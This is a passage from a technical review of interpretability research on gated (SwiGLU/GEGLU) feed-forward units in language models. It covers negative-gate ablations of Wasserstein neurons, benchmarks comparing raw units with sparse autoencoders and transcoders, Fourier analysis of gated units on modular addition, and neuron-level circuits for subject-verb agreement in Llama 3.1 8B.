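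The unit studies also contain no ablations, which would show how the model's predictions change when a unit is removed. When unit 31.9634 adds to "again" after "once", the word is already highly ranked, so the model might have chosen it anyway. *Weakening neurons*, a later paper by Gerstner and three co-authors accepted for EMNLP 2026, studies units that write against what they read. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, it finds that these units have a strong effect when their gate values are negative, which suggests that the "again" unit is not an isolated case.

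## Removing the negative side of the gate

A SwiGLU gate still lets a small signal through when it is closed, and this seems to be how the "again" unit in OLMo-7B promotes its word. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B depend on such signals. They set the negative gate inputs of about 1% of the units to zero, and all three models became worse at grammar, two of them drastically.

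### Choosing the units

Kong and colleagues chose the 1% for the unusual distribution of their gate inputs. In earlier work, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, had noticed that the dot products most units compute follow something close to a bell curve over many tokens, while those of a few units have a very irregular distribution. To measure this, they rescale a unit's dot products to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that only the shape matters, and calculate the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution:

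W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

Here F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a share z of the rescaled numbers fall, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for the normal distribution. To compute the distance, one sorts the numbers, compares each with the normal value of the same rank, and averages the gaps. In Llama 2 7B, an ordinary unit had a distance of 0.050 and an irregular one 0.524. A unit whose dot product took only two values, equally often, would have a distance of about 0.54. Sawmya and colleagues call the units with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons.

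These units also tend to give similar inputs very different dot products. For a pair of inputs, the input gap is the distance between them divided by the largest distance in the sample. The output gap is the difference between their dot products divided by the median difference. The unit's mapping difficulty is the ratio of output gap to input gap, averaged over pairs. If two inputs are a fifth of the maximum distance apart and their dot products differ by three times the median, that pair's ratio is 3/0.2 = 15.

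Kong and colleagues mostly ranked units by Wasserstein distance. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% is 143 units, and 115 to 130 of these are also in the top 1% by mapping difficulty. Ranking by mapping difficulty instead gave the same pattern of results.

Earlier work had already suggested that these units are important. Sawmya and colleagues set most of the weights of the top 3% of units in Llama 3 8B to zero, which damaged the model far more than doing the same to random units, and more than doing it to the units with the largest weights. But zeroing weights changes a unit's response to every input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gate's negative side from that of its positive side.

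### The edit and its controls

Kong and colleagues replaced g with max(g, 0) in the chosen units and changed nothing else in the model. A positive gate input still passes through SiLU, and a negative one now gives zero. Since SiLU never goes below about −0.28, the edit changes a gate output by at most about 0.28.

Even so, editing 2% of the units in each layer doubled perplexity on WikiText-2 in Llama and Mistral, and editing 5% doubled it in Qwen. Editing the same number of randomly chosen units had a much smaller effect.

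As a second control, they edited the units with the smallest Wasserstein distances, increasing the number until perplexity rose as much as it had with 1% of Wasserstein neurons. This took about 20% of the units in Qwen, 35% or 40% in Llama (they give both figures) and 50% in Mistral. Because this comparison uses the two ends of the ranking, it exaggerates how much a Wasserstein neuron differs from a typical unit.

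Neither control matches neurons by how much output the edit removes. A gate output of −0.2 contributes more to the layer's output if the up value is large or the value vector is long, and Wasserstein neurons might have larger up values or longer value vectors. A control that matched neurons by the length of the removed output would help to settle this.

### Grammar and other abilities

The perplexity-matched control is more useful for finding which abilities suffer. Kong and colleagues used two grammar tests, both made of sentence pairs with only one grammatical sentence. The model passes a pair if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers 13 broad categories. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only three kinds of construction: subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "herself", and negative polarity items (words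 such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context).

The other eight benchmarks cover common sense, science, reading and truthfulness. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average of the eight calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | Test | Unmodified | 1% Wasserstein | 1% random | Matched for perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
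| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

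In Llama and Mistral, the Wasserstein edit lowered TSE scores to near chance, while the matched edit left grammar intact but harmed the other abilities more than the Wasserstein edit did. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama's score rose from 94.6% to 95.4% with the Wasserstein edit and fell to 85.3% with the matched edit. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that each edit damages abilities that the other spares.

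The description doesn't fit Qwen, where the Wasserstein edit lowered the other eight scores slightly more than the matched edit did. Both edits hurt grammar, but the Wasserstein edit hurt it more.

In Llama and Mistral, removing the negative side of the gate lowers scores by 4 or 5 points on BLiMP and by about 30 on TSE, two tests of grammar. BLiMP averages over many more constructions, which probably explains much of the gap. TSE scores also don't always reflect damage to the model, since Mistral's rose by 2.6 points under the matched edit even though the model got worse at predicting text. Overall, the models get much worse at some constructions but hardly worse at most of BLiMP.

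Results for individual tokens agree with this. Compared with the matched edit in Llama, the Wasserstein edit made determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. These differences are relative to the average over all tokens, which Kong and colleagues subtracted first.

### Where and when the effect appears

To locate the damage, Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and edited one group at a time. Editing the first groups did the most harm. Editing only the first four layers raised the error on negative polarity items by 20%, and on BLiMP the largest increases were in subject–verb agreement and ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in). When they edited the groups cumulatively, starting from the lowest layers, errors kept growing. Early layers may do most of the grammatical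 processing here, but early edits could also do more harm simply because an error in layer 2 passes through 30 more layers.

Kong and colleagues traced how these units develop in Pythia, a family of ungated GELU models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In most sizes, the Wasserstein neurons became distinctive within about 50 billion tokens. They then edited the same 5% of units in Pythia 1.4B at successive checkpoints. The edit raised errors on both grammar tests more as the units' distributions became more irregular. Many things improve together during training, so a correlation like this could easily be a coincidence of timing, but the two control edits showed little or no such trend.

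### How a closed gate can tell inputs apart

One Pythia unit suggests a mechanism. Kong and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that unit 5176 separated most relative to their distance. Most involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, the unit gave both tokens negative numbers, one much more negative than the other, although one might expect it to give them opposite signs.

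Smooth activation functions dip below zero, then return toward it as the input becomes more negative. With SiLU, a gate input of −1 gives −0.27 and one of −6 gives −0.015. If the up value is 10 in both cases, the unit values are −2.7 and −0.15. Removing the negative side of the gate sets both to zero, which erases the difference between the two tokens. If we read the unit as a memory slot, neither token matches the gate half of its key, yet before the edit the slot returns clearly different amounts for them.

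It is less clear that this is what goes wrong in Llama. Most of Llama's strongly separated pairs had one positive and one negative gate input, and the edit only narrows the gap within those pairs. Pairs with two negative inputs were more common in early layers, and the edit did more damage in layers that had more of them. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because their edit is bound to affect such pairs most.

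### Flipping the sign

In a further set of tests, Kong and colleagues changed the activation function of the Wasserstein neurons in four ways.

| Gate output for negative g | Gate output for positive g | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SiLU(g) | large increase |
| SiLU(g) | g | very little change |
| SiLU(g) | 0 | larger increase than in the first row |
| −SiLU(g) | SiLU(g) | from 6.50 to 2277 with 2% of units |

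Zeroing the positive side did more damage than zeroing the negative side, so these units still contribute most when their gates are open. At 2% of units, flipping the negative outputs to positive did by far the most damage, even more than zeroing the positive side. The flip may do this much damage, even though the negative outputs are no larger than 0.28 in magnitude, because gates are closed on most tokens. If this is also true of Wasserstein neurons, the flip disturbs the model on nearly every token, while zeroing the positive side disturbs it on only a few.

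Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign of the negative outputs carries essential information, since flipping it preserves their size. But flipping also moves each output twice as far as zeroing does. An output of −0.2 changes by 0.2 when zeroed and by 0.4, in the same direction, when flipped. Some of the extra damage must come from this larger change. If the rise in log-loss grew with the square of the change, flipping would raise it four times as much as zeroing, which would put perplexity at around 100. The actual figure of 2277 is far higher, though a network need not follow a square law when the change is this large.

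Part of the damage may also come from changing a fairly constant contribution that later layers rely on. *RoShift* found that the gate outputs of many SwiGLU units cluster around a nonzero value, so a closed gate may provide such a contribution. Zeroing would remove it and flipping would reverse its sign, even if it did not help the model distinguish between inputs. Replacing each unit's negative gate outputs with their average would separate the two explanations, but none of the four edits does this.

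### Two meanings of "negative"

These experiments concern negative gate inputs, not negative unit values. A closed gate can give a unit value of either sign, so the edit removes both positive and negative unit values. It keeps every large negative unit value that comes from an open gate and a negative up value.

In the "again" unit, for example, the edit would remove the positive values that promote the word on tokens such as "once", but not the larger negative values that suppress it.

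So the study gives no evidence on whether a model needs units that subtract their value vectors. A comparable test would zero the unit value wherever g is positive and u is negative, as the second ReLU in dReLU does. This test would be harder to design because the sign of u, unlike the sign of g, is partly a matter of convention.

### Small values and "off"

Methods that skip units usually treat a small gate output as off. The results suggest this is safe for most units but quite unsafe for a few. Half of Mistral's units could have their negative gate outputs removed with the same increase in perplexity as removing them from a well-chosen 1%. The two groups can't be distinguished by size alone, because every negative gate output is small.

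Thresholds on absolute size have an advantage over ReLU. At 70% sparsity, the CATS cutoff of Lee and colleagues keeps the gate inputs for which SiLU is most negative, while ReLU discards them. This may be a large part of why Mistral 7B performed so much better with the threshold than after a switch to ReLU without further training. The switch also changes positive gate outputs, but in tests by Kong and colleagues that change had almost no effect. However, they applied it to only a few percent of units, and small errors could add up over a whole layer.

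### Why ReLU models can still work

Removing the negative side from 2% of units in a trained model doubles perplexity. Models retrained with ReLU, which removes it from all units, work well because retraining lets the other weights adjust. Zeroing the negative side after training therefore shows that the model uses it, but not whether the model could have learned to work without it.

Lomeli and colleagues trained models from scratch with several combinations of ReLU and SiLU, one of which is the same function that the edit creates, applied to every unit. With this function, perplexity was about 3% higher than with ordinary SiLU at 1.5 billion parameters and 6% higher at 3 billion. The difference may be even smaller in ungated models. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models of the OPT design on 100 billion tokens with SiLU, GELU, ReLU and a function in between, and all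 of them performed about equally well. Similarly, Ge and colleagues found that capping large positive gate outputs harmed trained models, but small models trained without such outputs did fine.

A trained model can also adapt to ReLU quickly. Lomeli and colleagues found a final ReLU phase essential, but it took up only the last 5% of training. The learning rate had by then fallen to about a sixtieth of its peak, so fairly small changes to the weights were enough.

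Where the lost distinctions go is an open question. In OPT 1.3B, which had ReLU from the start, Kong and colleagues found the irregular part of the Wasserstein neurons' distributions on the positive side, which ReLU preserves. Retraining may also move it there in models converted to ReLU. The stable histograms of Llama's gate inputs don't rule out such a shift in 1% of units.

Converted models may also be somewhat worse at grammar without anyone having noticed. The benchmarks that Mirzadeh and colleagues used are mostly of the same kind as the eight in the table, and Mistral lost only 1 point on those eight but 30 on TSE. Running TSE on a converted model before and after retraining would be an easy way to find out.

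## Scoring hidden units against learned features

Gerstner and Schütze chose six unusually clear units, and Kong and colleagues chose the most irregular 1%, so neither study shows how readable an ordinary gated unit is. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues scored randomly drawn units with tests designed for learned features, the main alternative to reading units. Their most detailed results come from one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B, which uses GEGLU, and Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU.

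### SAEs and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that takes a vector x from inside a model, computes a longer list of features, and rebuilds x from them:

x̂ = Σⱼ ReLU(x · eⱼ + bⱼ) dⱼ + c

Here eⱼ and dⱼ are the input weights and output vector of feature j, bⱼ shifts its threshold, and c is a constant vector. Apart from the constants, this is the formula of the older ReLU feed-forward layer, so SAE features can be exactly zero and never change sign, unlike gated units. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. In the Gemma SAEs, about 100 of 16,384 features are active on a typical token.

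A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, while the SAEs in this study only reconstruct the layer's output.

The case for learned features is that single units often respond to several unrelated things. A model may represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that involves many units. An SAE has room to separate these concepts, with 16,384 features for Gemma's 9,216 units and about 32,000 for Llama's 14,336.

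Ye and colleagues treated the feed-forward layer as a ready-made SAE, with unit values as features, because the layer already splits its output into a sum of vectors. The raw version uses every unit value, while the top-10 version keeps ten units per token and sets the rest to zero. They also tried rescaling each value vector to length 1 and multiplying the unit value by the old length, but this changed most scores very little because the lengths were already similar. As a baseline, they scored the units of an untrained network with random weights.

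The tests come from *SAEBench*, a suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. Higher is better in every column except absorption.

| Model | Version | Explanation score | Probing accuracy | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal | Output variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw units | 0.71 | 82.7% | 0.000 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Top 10 units | 0.77 | 76.8% | 0.000 | 0.05 | 16% |
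| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 84.6% | 0.087 | 0.17 | 70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.79 | 85.4% | 0.025 | 0.10 | 64% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random network | 0.68 | 79.8% | 0.007 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw units | 0.75 | 87.6% | 0.000 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 10 units | 0.81 | 83.2% | 0.000 | 0.03 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE | 0.82 | 87.9% | 0.097 | 0.22 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random network | 0.66 | 83.7% | 0.002 | 0.05 | 100% |

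### Describing a unit in words

For the explanation score, a language model reads texts on which a unit or feature is active and writes a short description, such as "words related to accounting". A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the unit or feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Always answering "inactive" can earn a high score, which narrows the useful range of the scale. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues describe, ten of the 14 texts are random, and the other four are drawn from texts that activate the feature. If none of the random texts activates it, this strategy scores 0.71, the same as the raw Gemma units. Ye and colleagues describe a test with only two active texts, where the strategy would score 0.86, higher than anything in the table.

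The score expected from guessing is harder to determine for a raw unit than for an SAE feature. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, but a gated unit is positive on perhaps half of them, so almost any random text contains a token with a small positive value. If the test counts these values as activations, the description is scored on responses that hardly matter.

That may be why the top-10 version does so much better. It contains the same units with the same weights, so the rise from 0.75 to 0.81 in Llama means that a short description fits a unit's strong responses better than all its responses together, not that the units became clearer. One would expect this from Geva and colleagues' annotation of top prefixes.

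Ye and colleagues report margins of about ±0.27 on these scores and conclude that the methods hardly differ. Those margins probably reflect the spread between features, which is a poor guide to the uncertainty of an average over many features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on a single SAE, and the average varied by only about 0.004. Chanin calculates that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. By that threshold, the SAEs' lead of 0.07 over raw units is reliable, but their lead of 0.01 over the top 10 could easily be noise.

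The random network is a more serious problem for both sides. Training raised the score of raw units by only 0.03 in Gemma and about 0.10 in Llama. The table has no top-10 version of the random network, so we can't tell how much of the top-10 score comes from discarding small values. It also has no SAE trained on a random network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* makes that comparison for the Pythia models and reports that, in many settings, SAEs scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. A good explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

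### What the ten strongest units leave out

The last column of the table, which Ye and colleagues say little about, bears directly on the memory picture. If a few matching keys determined a layer's output, the ten strongest units should reproduce most of it. They explain 16% of the variance in Gemma and 24% in Llama, so the remaining error is about 92% as long as the original signal in Gemma and 87% as long in Llama.

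The ten strongest units on a token could have descriptions that fit them about as well as SAE descriptions fit SAE features, and still account for less than a quarter of the layer's output. The rest comes from units that are individually weak. This is not very surprising, since Llama 3.1 8B needed thousands of units per layer in the tests by Szatkowski and colleagues.

Ten units are only about 0.1% of the layer's 9,216, though, so 16% is a large share. Under the ideal Laplace distribution, the ten largest values would hold about 3% of the squared size in Gemma and 2% in Llama. If value vectors are about equally long and roughly perpendicular, ten units would explain the same shares of the output. The real layers are several times more concentrated, so some units stand out on each token.

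The Gemma SAE has two advantages over the top-10 version in this comparison. It uses about 100 features per token rather than ten units, and it can add its constant vector c on every token. The top-10 version also sets every other unit to zero, which *RoShift* found to be a poor "off" value for many gated units. Explained variance weights all directions equally, so 16% could understate how much the ten units matter for predicting the next word. Measuring perplexity with only those ten units would show whether it does.

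Gating does not seem to be the main reason for the low figures. In seven Pythia models, which have no gate, the top ten units explained between 5% and 28%, with no steady trend as the layers became wider.

### Finding and separating concepts

Probing tests whether a few units carry information about a property of a text, such as its language or the profession of the person it describes. The test averages each unit's value over a text, picks the few units whose averages differ most between texts with and without the property, and trains a simple classifier on those units. In both of these layers the SAE is slightly ahead, although Ye and colleagues describe raw units as comparable to SAEs or slightly better. The lead in Llama is 0.3 points, well within the noise that Chanin measured.

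The top-10 version scores lower than the random network in both models. When Ye and colleagues kept more units per token in Gemma, probing accuracy rose and the explanation score fell. Strong responses are easier to describe, but the weaker ones evidently contain much of the information about the text. The random network's good result is also a reason for caution, because even a random mixture of a text's tokens contains a lot of information about its language or subject.

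Absorption is a fault that SAEs can develop because training rewards them for using few features. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "snake". On "snake", the SAE can use one feature instead of two by leaving the first off and having the second also represent the starting letter. The first feature then stands for words starting with S, except for some arbitrary ones.

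Raw units score almost zero on this measure, which Ye and colleagues count as an advantage. It is one in the sense that nothing pushed the units to develop this fault. But the random network also scores almost zero, so a low score can't show that units represent concepts cleanly. The test measures whether individual features take over a sizeable part of a concept, so a layer that spreads the concept thinly over thousands of units would pass.

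The SAEs' largest lead is in removing spurious correlations. The test starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender, then zeroes the 20 features most closely tied to the unwanted property. A score of 1 means the classifier becomes as accurate as one trained properly on the intended property. The SAEs score 0.17 and 0.22, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for raw units.

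Chanin recommends dropping this test. On artificial data with known features, a perfect set of features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs when the test removed ten features. When it removed 50 or more, better SAEs tended to score lower. Ye and colleagues also warn that the results are unstable. Even if the test worked well, it would favour SAEs here, because removing 20 features takes away a large share of the 100 or so active on a token, while removing 20 units takes away a tiny share of several thousand.

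Ye and colleagues put more weight on RAVEL, which tests whether editing one fact about an entity leaves other facts about it unchanged. For example, the test replaces feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan. The model should still say that people in Paris speak French. The other facts stayed the same about 95% of the time with raw units and about 99% with SAEs. But the edits changed the intended fact only 1.2% of the time with raw Gemma units and 0.2% with the SAE, and an edit that changes nothing necessarily leaves the other facts unchanged.

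The edit probably fails because a feed-forward layer adds only one contribution to the residual stream, which already contains a lot of information about Paris. When Chanin ran RAVEL on an SAE for the residual stream of the same Gemma model, the SAE scored 0.68 on changing the intended fact. The near-tie between units and SAEs on RAVEL is therefore weak evidence of how well either separates concepts.

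### A human reader

One of the authors also judged 50 units or features of each kind from the Gemma layer, without seeing which kind each one was. For each one, the author read the ten texts where its value was highest, from a collection of 200 million tokens.

| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern | Correct guesses of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 6 | 8 | 36 | 86% |
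| Top 10 units | 9 | 9 | 32 | 28% |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 | 13% |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 | 18% |

Surface patterns included a unit for the word "now" and an SAE feature for "return" in computer code. Concepts included a unit for coasts and an SAE feature for names of countries and regions.

The annotator found no clear pattern in 36 of 50 raw units and 35 of 50 SAE features. With samples this small, the true rates could easily differ by more than ten percentage points in either direction. The transcoder had 27 readable features, compared with 14 readable raw units, a gap that would seldom arise by chance. However, most of this gap comes from features that track surface patterns, and Ye and colleagues emphasise that the number of concepts was about the same everywhere.

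Geva and colleagues' annotators found a pattern for every key they examined, but they needed only three matching texts out of 25 to count one. The SAE features also failed the newer test 70% of the time, so the difference between the two studies may be due as much to stricter judging as to the change from ReLU to gated layers.

The last column shows that hiding the source did not work for raw units. In a separate task, the annotator recognised 86% of them, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The annotator recognised them by their small and highly variable values, not by the meaning of the texts. An annotator who can recognise raw units and has a stake in the result might judge them more kindly or more harshly. The comparison between the top-10 version and the SAE doesn't have this problem, since the annotator couldn't tell those apart.

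### Only the positive half

SAE features are never negative, so it makes sense to count one as active when it is above zero. Ye and colleagues apply the same rule to gated units, whose negative values can be just as large. They also rank example texts by value, so the texts that give a unit its most negative values never appear in the human rating or the explanation prompts.

The main text describes the top-10 version only as keeping the largest activations, but the appendix specifies the largest absolute values. If the software ranks units by absolute value, the ten it keeps for each token include strongly negative ones. These contribute to the 16% and 24% of explained variance but count as inactive in the explanation test. If the software ranked signed values, it would discard every strongly negative unit, which would partly explain the low variance figures.

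A gated unit's sign is partly a convention, so under the positive-only rule, the texts the annotator reads depend on which of two equivalent versions training happened to produce. The "when" unit in OLMo-7B, whose readable cases have negative values, would probably count as uninterpretable, while its sign-flipped equivalent would look like a clear memory for "when".

Some of the 36 unreadable units in Gemma may therefore have readable negative activations. Rating positive and negative activations separately, as the *GLUScope* tool allows, would show how many do. The probing test does use negative values, but it averages over a text, so they can cancel out positive ones.

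Excluding negative values may also limit the SAEs. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that many concepts have two ends, such as positive and negative sentiment, and that an ordinary SAE has to split them into two features or lose one end. It proposes SAEs that keep the largest values of either sign. The evidence that this helps is mixed, since *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that such SAEs reconstructed the activations of a small Pythia model and an image model less accurately than the usual kind. If the argument is right for some concepts, a gated unit that takes both signs could represent them naturally, and a reader would need to see both its positive and negative activations to notice.

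### Do units and learned features match?

The two methods can find different things even when their scores are similar. For each unit in the Gemma layer, Ye and colleagues looked for the transcoder feature whose output vector had the highest cosine similarity to the unit's own. Only 527 of the 9,216 units (5.7%) had a match with a cosine above 0.9. The best cosine was below 0.3 for 41% of units and 66% of transcoder features.

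This search also misses sign-flipped matches. A unit that does exactly what a transcoder feature does, but with flipped signs, would have a cosine of −1 with that feature and count as unmatched. If training produces both versions equally often, the true number of close matches could be about twice the number found.

The matched units were much easier to interpret. An annotator found a pattern in 23 of 50 matched pairs but in only 9 of 50 unmatched units. This fits the idea that a small minority of units correspond to single concepts and work much like memory slots, while most units mix several concepts. This result is the study's best support for learned features, although the paper is sceptical of them.

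Ye and colleagues reply that a separate network can introduce patterns of its own. Among the transcoder features without a matching unit, 28% represented concepts. The transcoder may have separated concepts that the units had mixed, or it may have invented them, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from their analysis. Ye and colleagues prefer units if the two methods score about equally, because units are simpler, need no extra training and reproduce the layer exactly. Other researchers favour units for tracing how a model produces a particular behaviour, and Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that units are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

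Preferring units because they are simpler is reasonable when the scores measure what we care about. But the tests on which units and SAEs score about the same often do little to distinguish a trained network from a random one, or barely work for either method. The results justify using raw units as a baseline for any new SAE, but they are weaker evidence that units are readable.

### Orderly layers with disorderly units

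A gated layer can be orderly even though its individual units look unclear, as a small arithmetic task shows. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to compute (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. Earlier researchers had found that ungated networks solve this task using units whose values rise and fall in regular waves as the answer goes from 0 to 112.

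Fourier concentration measures a unit's clarity without a human judge. It is the share of the unit's variation that belongs to its strongest frequency. A pure wave has a concentration of 1, and random noise would have about 0.08. Smithline and Mascioli also measured it for principal components, which are the weighted sums of unit values that vary most across inputs. The ungated networks had 512 units and the gated networks had 340, so their parameter counts were nearly equal.

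| Fourier concentration | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Average single unit | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Top principal component | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Average of the top six components | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Single gated units are half as clear as ungated ones, but combinations of them are slightly clearer. The figure for ungated units may be too low, because only three of the five ungated runs learned the task within the time limit, according to the appendix.

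Smithline and Mascioli measured the two branches of one gated network separately and found a concentration of 0.36 for the gate branch and 0.37 for the up branch, but only 0.22 for their product. So each branch responds fairly cleanly on its own, and multiplying their outputs causes most of the loss of concentration.

Trigonometry suggests why. Suppose a unit's gate branch follows cos 3s and its up branch follows cos 5s, where s increases with a + b. Ignoring the activation function, the unit's value is

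cos 3s · cos 5s = ½ cos 8s + ½ cos 2s

A unit that computes cos 3s · cos 5s produces ½ cos 2s + ½ cos 8s, an equal mixture of two new frequencies. A second unit that computes sin 3s · sin 5s produces ½ cos 2s − ½ cos 8s. Subtracting the second unit from the first leaves cos 8s, a single frequency that neither unit produces by itself. This requires each unit's value to take both signs.

If language models use gated units like this, a list of units and their top-activating texts would miss the pattern, because each unit is only one term in a sum. A learned feature could recover it by reading the units in combination. But modular addition has a compact solution that applies to every input, whereas a language model also has to store many separate facts, and this experiment doesn't show that those facts must be spread over several units. The matched units in Gemma suggest that some things in a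 language model have a mostly dedicated unit.

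## Tracing a behaviour to a few hundred Llama units

Benchmarks like these measure how a unit responds across all kinds of text. Researchers can also start from a single behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and look for the units that produce it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B to about 200 of the roughly 459,000 hidden units in its 32 layers.

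### Circuits and their scores

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. Its nodes here are hidden units, and the same unit at two positions in a sentence counts as two nodes. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues let its units work normally and mean-ablate every other unit, setting each to its average value over a dataset.

The agreement test uses pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. "The parents" should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is". Harder sentences put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Let m₀ be its value when every unit is at its average. Then

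faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working normally − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit set to averages − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 in the full model and m₀ is 1. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If m is 1.2 with everything except the circuit working, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05, so the other units can hardly replace the circuit.

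The attention layers are not among the nodes and stay active throughout, so a faithfulness of 1 doesn't mean that the circuit could do the task alone.

### Unit values instead of layer outputs

Most earlier work on circuits compared SAE features with the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output and found that the coordinates did badly. These are coordinates of the residual stream and have no special status. When one unit's activation changes, the layer adds a different multiple of that unit's value vector, which slightly changes nearly all 4,096 output coordinates. A circuit made of coordinates therefore needs many nodes to capture the effect of one unit.

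Arora and colleagues built circuits from the unit values h, before the output matrix mixes them. These circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from layer outputs with similar scores. The important units were also spread more evenly through the model than the important output coordinates, which were concentrated in the last two layers.

### Scoring a unit

Testing hundreds of thousands of units one at a time would take far too long, so the method estimates each unit's effect from a gradient, the rate at which m changes as h changes. An ordinary gradient is reliable only for small changes, because the model is not linear. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two values of h. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which needs only one backward pass through a simplified model:

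1. Run the model on a sentence and record all its internal values.
2. Treat the sigmoid in each SiLU as a constant. SiLU(g) becomes g times a fixed number s, and a unit's value becomes s · g · u. Treat the attention weights and the scaling in the normalization steps as constants too.
3. Work backwards from m to every unit, halving the gradient wherever it passes through a product of g and u.
4. Multiply each unit's gradient by the change in its value between the two sentences of a pair, and average over the training pairs.
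5. Keep the units with the highest scores, and test the circuit in the original model.

The halving prevents double counting. With g = 2 and u = 3, s is 0.88 and h is 5.28. The gradient with respect to g is s · u = 2.64, which gives g a credit of 2 × 2.64 = 5.28. The same calculation gives u a credit of 5.28, so without halving the two credits would add up to twice the unit's value. Halving gives each 2.64. The two branches always share the credit equally, so these scores can't show which branch did the selecting.

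Freezing the sigmoid is a cruder simplification. If g changes from 2 to −2, the real gate output falls from 1.76 to −0.24, but the simplified model predicts −1.76. The simplified model does not capture the gate closing, so the test in the original model matters.

The score handles negative values without a special rule. Suppose a unit's value is −3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and its value vector favours "is", so raising h by 1 lowers m by 0.2 on the plural sentence. The change in h is −4, and the score is −4 × −0.2 = 0.8. The unit supports "are" by subtracting a vector that favours "is". If we flip the signs of its up weights and value vector, the change becomes 4, the gradient becomes 0.2, and the score is still 0.8. The positive-only rule in the tests by Ye and colleagues would have counted the original unit as inactive on "The parents".

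### About 200 units for agreement

For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues used 300 training pairs to choose a circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs. With RelP, circuits of about 200 units had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four types. That is about one in 2,300 of the model's units. The share of nodes is even smaller, because each unit counts as a separate node at each position.

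The near-perfect completeness is perhaps the more surprising result. The other 458,000 or so units still respond to the sentence but barely help the model produce the right verb form. The rest of the feed-forward layers evidently provide little backup for agreement in these sentences.

With integrated gradients, circuits of units were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but with RelP they were about the same size. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits of unit values were again much smaller than circuits of layer outputs, and almost as small as those of SAE features. Making the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B about four times as wide did not change the results much.

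Many behaviours have no matched pairs of sentences, so Arora and colleagues also scored units using only the original sentences. The score is then h times the gradient, as if the comparison value were zero. Circuits built from unit values were still considerably smaller than those built from the other representations, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

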